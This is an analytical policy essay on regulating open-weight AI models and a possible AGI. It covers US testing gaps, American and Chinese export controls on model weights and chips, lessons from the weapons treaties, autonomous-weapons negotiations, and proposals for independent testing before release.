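No general federal law requires an American developer to test a model before publishing its weights. *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, an opinion article in Mint by Andreessen Horowitz investors with a financial interest in open models, correctly reports that a Commerce Department agency studied these models and concluded that their marginal risks did not justify restrictions. But the agency reached that conclusion in 2024, when open models were much weaker at hacking than GLM-5.3 is.

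President Trump issued an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, and the White House now has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risks. The Next Web reported that the framework did not cover open models when it began. If the aim is to prevent misuse, leaving them out is hard to defend, because an open developer needs a review's results before it publishes.

The omission may have a practical reason. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to volunteer for an American review. But the omission would matter a great deal if an American company published an AGI. California's SB 53 would require a large developer to publish its safety plans and report serious incidents, but the developer would not have to pass a test.

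Congress has shown more interest in promoting American open models than in restricting them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported progress on the Open-Source AI Leadership Act in early September. The bill would encourage use of American open models and require regular public warnings about models from foreign adversaries, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an opinion article in Chinese state media. Such warnings might persuade an American bank to avoid a Chinese model, but a fraud gang would have no reason to heed them.

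#### The export rule that exempted published weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of chips and model weights. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the controls on weights applied only to closed models. They covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Published weights needed no licence, and neither did a closed model weaker than the best open one.

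The department had a sensible reason for this, since guarding a model achieves little if foreign states can download a better one. But the rule protected closed models from theft and resale without restricting open release. A company might have needed a licence to send an AGI's weights to one customer abroad, but it would not have needed one to publish them.

The department never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, which the law firm Pillsbury says left companies to decide how much risk to take. The department formally rescinded it in November 2026, when it issued a new rule on chips.

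The government can still use export law against a particular closed model, as it did by letter with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. It is unsettled whether a similar letter could lawfully stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. The developer would probably argue that publication is free speech, as programmers of encryption software did.

### Controlling chips instead of models

Chip controls limit what people can do with a model even after its weights are public. They can also restrict a foreign state that never agreed to them, if the chips or the technology in the chips comes from the country that sets the controls.

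For years, Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. A Commerce Department rule released on 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a company from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 NVIDIA H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

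Data centres that can share work count as one for this purpose. Suppliers must also check who owns the direct customer. The limit also covers an intermediary that trains a model for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Separately, exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though US-based companies that report their shipments are exempt. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that chips sent to those five countries were unusually likely to end up elsewhere.

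The limit slows the training of new models much more than it prevents misuse of a published one. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training. At 40% of that speed, 750 of them would take about two years to do 2×10²⁵ operations, roughly what the largest Chinese models needed. But in NVIDIA's guide, one copy of Kimi K3 runs on 32 H200s, so 750 of those chips could run 23 copies. If an AGI needed a hundred times as much hardware as K3, a single copy would take 3,200 chips, more than four times the limit. A gang that rented one server to run a smaller model would stay far below the limit.

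Early signs suggest the rule could slow Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. One person familiar with the company thought Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. These forecasts come from anonymous sources and were made within weeks of the rule taking effect on 19 November. The same sources blame part of the delay at Moonshot's rival Z.AI on American companies' better defences against distillation.

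The rule may also face a legal challenge. The Commerce Department used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had asked Congress to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department now claims that the rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) expects this to surprise many of the companies involved.

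American chip policy has also changed direction within a single year. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some sales to China easier by moving exports of chips like the H200 to case-by-case review. If preventing misuse depends on a foreign state lacking chips, that protection could weaken whenever the US government wants a trade deal.

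### China's support for openness, and its limits

In his July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also asked for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against quoting one without the other and thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, require companies that serve the Chinese public to exclude content such as calls to overthrow the state. Webster notes that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in biology or hacking. They offer little protection against government abuse, since they already make companies do some of the government's work of watching for dissent.

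Beijing has since moved towards controlling releases. In early July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. A company would need a licence to send abroad the weights or core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

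- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Recognised rankings place it in the world's top ten, whether for overall performance, usage, safety or something else.

ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first condition, but Kimi K3 and three others met the second. Developers could get under the parameter limit by making a model slightly smaller, though the third condition might still cover a strong model.

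The draft is much milder for open models than it sounds. In answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), ministry officials promised automatic licences for open-source releases, approved almost as soon as a company files. The controls would not cover technology that is already public or access to a hosted model. They would be more restrictive for a company that privately delivered its weights to a foreign customer.

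Officials might use one part of the draft to block the open release of an AGI. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code that meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The ministry said it feared misuse by "non-state actors" and other malicious groups. An AGI could presumably write such code, but officials would have to decide whether a general system counts as hacking technology, and the draft's scope is still unclear.

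China's revised technology export list was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Only a duty to register exports in advance is in force, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) stresses that registering is different from getting a licence. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release by 22 October, according to a state-linked account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights a few weeks after the duty began.

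Companies may already be adapting to the ban they expect. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced its Hy4 model's hacking functions before release and that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship without publishing the weights. Both companies may have had other reasons. Alibaba can earn more from a model that customers can't run themselves, and researchers had just found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

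None of this restricts the Chinese state. The draft controls what leaves the country, so the army could keep using any model at home. It would also let Beijing choose which foreign governments get an AGI that developers aren't allowed to publish. The ministry promises easier exports to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* warns that an institution that can spread these models can also ration them.

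### What two weapons treaties show

Most AI laws make exceptions for militaries, but the treaties on biological and chemical weapons were written to restrain them. Neither treaty mentions AI, but both cover weapons developed with it. A state that used an AGI to develop a biological weapon would break the Biological Weapons Convention just as it would if human scientists did the work.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans weapons designed to deliver them. Because the ban depends on purpose, scientists may still grow dangerous germs to make vaccines. This also makes cheating hard to prove, since a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can use much of the same equipment.

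Under the Biological Weapons Convention, no international body inspects members' laboratories. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft.

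The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors check them. A member may also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, though none has ever done so. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles.

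Inspections did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over weapons, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, a very light punishment for gassing people. The investigators did establish who was responsible, whereas after the Soviet anthrax leak nobody could do so officially for 13 years.

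An AGI inspectorate could probably check training more easily than use. Data centres big enough to train a leading model use as much electricity as a town, so a state would struggle to hide one. Inspectors could count the chips and perhaps check what they were being used to train. Misuse of an AGI that ran on one server would be much harder to find, because a ministry could put that server in any office. If such a system were released openly, inspecting its use would be almost pointless, since every government could have unregistered copies.

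### The talks on autonomous weapons

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Whatever weapon they use, commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the dispute is over whether to add specific bans, because a commander who doesn't know what the weapon will hit may be unable to meet these duties.

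Countries have discussed banning autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN committee resolution calling for negotiations. The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Members agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument, and government experts will recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

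The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. Both reactions make sense. Countries had never before agreed to draft an instrument, but armies don't have to change anything before 2028, and may not have to then either.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), relaying The Guardian, says that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits.

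States that want a ban could write a treaty without the others, as they did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they wanted mines to defend themselves. An AGI ban without the leading AI states would be even harder to sustain, since every member would know that its strongest rivals were free to use AGI.

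### Who can punish a state?

No world police force enforces these rules against states. When a state breaks one, its victims have to show that the state was responsible, find a court or council with power over it, and then get somebody to enforce the decision.

Nicaragua's case against the United States shows how attempts to hold a state responsible for the acts of a group it supports, and to enforce a judgment against that state, can fail. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming the Contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. But the court did not hold it responsible for the rebels' own abuses, because paying and training them did not prove "effective control" over those acts. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance with the judgment, the United States vetoed the resolution.

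An open release could make it harder to prove that a government controlled a militia or propaganda contractor. A government that gave either one a closed AGI would have to share access or weights, which might leave evidence. With a published AGI, the group could download its own copy, and investigators would have to find some other link to the government. A hosted service also keeps logs, like those Anthropic had when it investigated GTG-1002.

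Some hostile acts may not violate international law, which has no general ban on spying. A state that uses an AGI to find flaws in a rival's power grid might break that country's criminal law without clearly breaking a treaty. Switching off the grid would be more likely to violate international law, especially if people died.

States have immunity, so a court in one country usually can't try another state for sovereign acts such as military operations. A serving president also has personal immunity from foreign criminal courts. In July 2025, France's highest court cancelled an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad over chemical attacks in Syria because he had been president when judges issued it. He had lost power by the time of the ruling, so judges could issue a new one. An AGI that helped a ruler stay in power for life could make this personal immunity permanent in practice.

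Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto action against itself or its allies. Russia used its veto in 2017 to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation into who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The United States and China, the two states most likely to have an AGI first, both hold this veto.

The remaining checks are weaker but have sometimes worked:

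- **Domestic courts** can rule against their own government, as one did in part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, if someone finds out what the government did and the judges are independent.
- **Sanctions** work best against a state that needs something from abroad. The chip rule puts pressure on China because China still needs American chips. The United States depends on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, but both countries rely on it for their defence and would be very reluctant to cut it off.
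- **Refusal by officials or suppliers** can delay an abuse or bring it to light, though less so once a government has its own copy of an open AGI.

Publishing an AGI would also weaken sanctions on access to the model, since nobody could cut off a state that already had the weights. Chip controls would still have some effect, but little on a state with enough chips of its own.

### Testing every capable model before release

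Amodei's proposal to require tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would fill the largest gap in American AI law. China's draft requires developers to file paperwork but doesn't require them to show that a model is safe to publish. The EU requires tests but lets developers run them themselves.

To prevent misuse, a law would have to specify who runs the tests, what result counts as a failure and what happens next. Independent testers would be better than developers, who want their models to pass. They would also have to test an open model after modifying it as an attacker could, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A closed model could pass with its safeguards in place, so the same AGI might be lawful to host and unlawful to publish. Open developers would see this as unfair, but it follows from what each developer can still control.

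The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a milder version that rewards developers instead of compelling them. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. To get it, they would have to publish capable open models regularly, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This could produce safer American alternatives to Chinese models. But a company that didn't want the protection could still publish an untested AGI, so the plan would not ban dangerous releases.

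#### If one major state declines

If developers in another country can build and publish an equal AGI, a testing law only delays open release. Suppose an American AGI fails its test in January and stays closed. A Chinese developer six months behind could publish an equivalent in July if its government has no such law. If the chip rule doubled that lag, the equivalent would not be available until the following January. This is why chip controls and testing laws work better together than either does alone.

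The second state's agreement matters most if the AGI could help with biological weapons, because a few months' delay helps much less against a new virus than against hacking. A refusal by a country without leading developers would matter less, unless companies moved there and could get enough chips to build an AGI.

If both leading states did agree, each could check the other's compliance fairly easily, and more easily than it could check a promise about biological weapons research. A developer can't publish weights secretly, and foreign experts could test them within days. The tests would sometimes come too late to stop copies spreading, but a government that allowed a bad release would be caught and might not risk another.

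The United States and China also share an interest in such an agreement. Both say they fear hackers and other non-state groups, and neither gains much if anyone can download the means to attack its hospitals. Both have been less willing to limit their own armed forces, so they are more likely to agree on what companies may publish than on what their militaries may do.

Even a perfect testing law of this kind would not cover an AGI that a government built or took over and never released. To cover it, the law would have to require testing before anyone uses a system, including inside the military, and require that the results go to someone the government can't dismiss.
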